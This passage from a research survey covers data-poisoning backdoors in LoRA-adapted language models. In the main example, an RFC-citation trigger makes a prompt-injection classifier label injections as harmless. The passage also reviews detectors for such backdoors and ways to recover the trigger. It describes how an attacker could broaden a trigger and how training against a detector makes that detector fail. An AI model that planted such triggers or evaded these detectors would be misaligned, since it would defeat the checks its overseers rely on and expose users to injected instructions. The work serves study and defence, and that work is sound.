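Recent experiments with fixed phrases show how strongly language models prefer such shortcuts. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied LoRA adapters, small files of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task. The task was to label a user's message as harmless or as a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack an AI system through its input. Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Each was a real injection preceded by "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and labelled as harmless. (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet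 standards.)

With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked every time on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and accuracy on clean messages stayed at about 96%. Lelle then tried other phrases on an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples.

| Text placed before the injection | Labelled harmless (%) |
|---|---|
| The trained phrase | 100 |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96 |
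| RFC citations without a section number | 90 |
| Other standards with a section number, such as ISO 27001 | 17 |
| A section number alone | 5 |

The adapter had learned to react to "RFC", not to citations of technical standards in general. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same phrase produced a backdoor that responded to "per", the first word of the phrase. Phrases beginning with "per" activated the backdoor about 90% of the time, and even a string of rare words starting with "perfunctory" activated it.

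A longer trigger of common words, written to look like an administrator's override, gave a third outcome. It activated the backdoor 79% of the time on average and still did so after small changes in wording, but no other kind of phrase in the test set activated it. What a model learns from a trigger therefore depends on both the phrase and the model.

These experiments leave open whether models can learn a style or a grammatical pattern. Every poisoned example contained the same phrase, so the model could learn the trigger from just one of its words. To make any citation of a standard work, an attacker could vary the citations and add correctly labelled examples that contain "RFC" in other contexts. WaNet and DFST also use counterexamples to keep the model from relying on a simpler feature.

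### Can a defender find the trigger in a language model?

Lelle tested two detectors, one based on the model's behaviour and the other on its weights. The behavioural detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often that phrase changes the label to harmless. It then computes the average rate across all phrases and the gap between that average and the highest rate. If one phrase works 53% of the time and the average is 9%, the gap of 44 points suggests a narrow backdoor.

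Lelle compared 30 poisoned adapters with 4 clean ones. Both scores separated the two groups perfectly, even without the trained phrase, as long as the set included other RFC citations. Without any RFC citations, one score detected 83% of the poisoned adapters and the other 87%, with no false alarms. Four clean adapters are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. The same thresholds also worked on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

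The weight-based detector measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread over the parts of the model. Its AUC is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 1.00 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter one. On the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

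A defender can also find the trigger itself from a model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to strengthen many of the same tokens, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, without running the suspect model.

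An attacker who knew the detection method could defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on every model, while the trigger still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change.

Shen and colleagues instead train the poisoned model to output its own trigger. The model generates a phrase, and the method attaches it to ten harmful requests that the model should refuse. Reinforcement learning then rewards phrases for making the model comply and for being short. The model became able to output the trigger suddenly, over a few training steps. Across five kinds of backdoor, a filter built on the recovered triggers detected triggered inputs with an average accuracy of 95.6%. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to know what misbehaviour to look for.

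All three approaches would need changes to find a trigger that is a style or a topic. A set of opening phrases contains no styles, Khilar's method can identify only a token, and Shen and colleagues' reward assumes a short text that can be attached to any request. They might still work if the model has learned to recognize a style by a few characteristic words, just as ABS detected DFST's purple tint. If training has prevented the model from relying on such words, a defender would have to search over ways of rewriting text, as UNICORN searches over ways of altering images.

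There is little direct evidence on triggers defined by meaning. Khilar describes one earlier attempt to find them by tracing a model's behaviour back to interpretable features inside it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.
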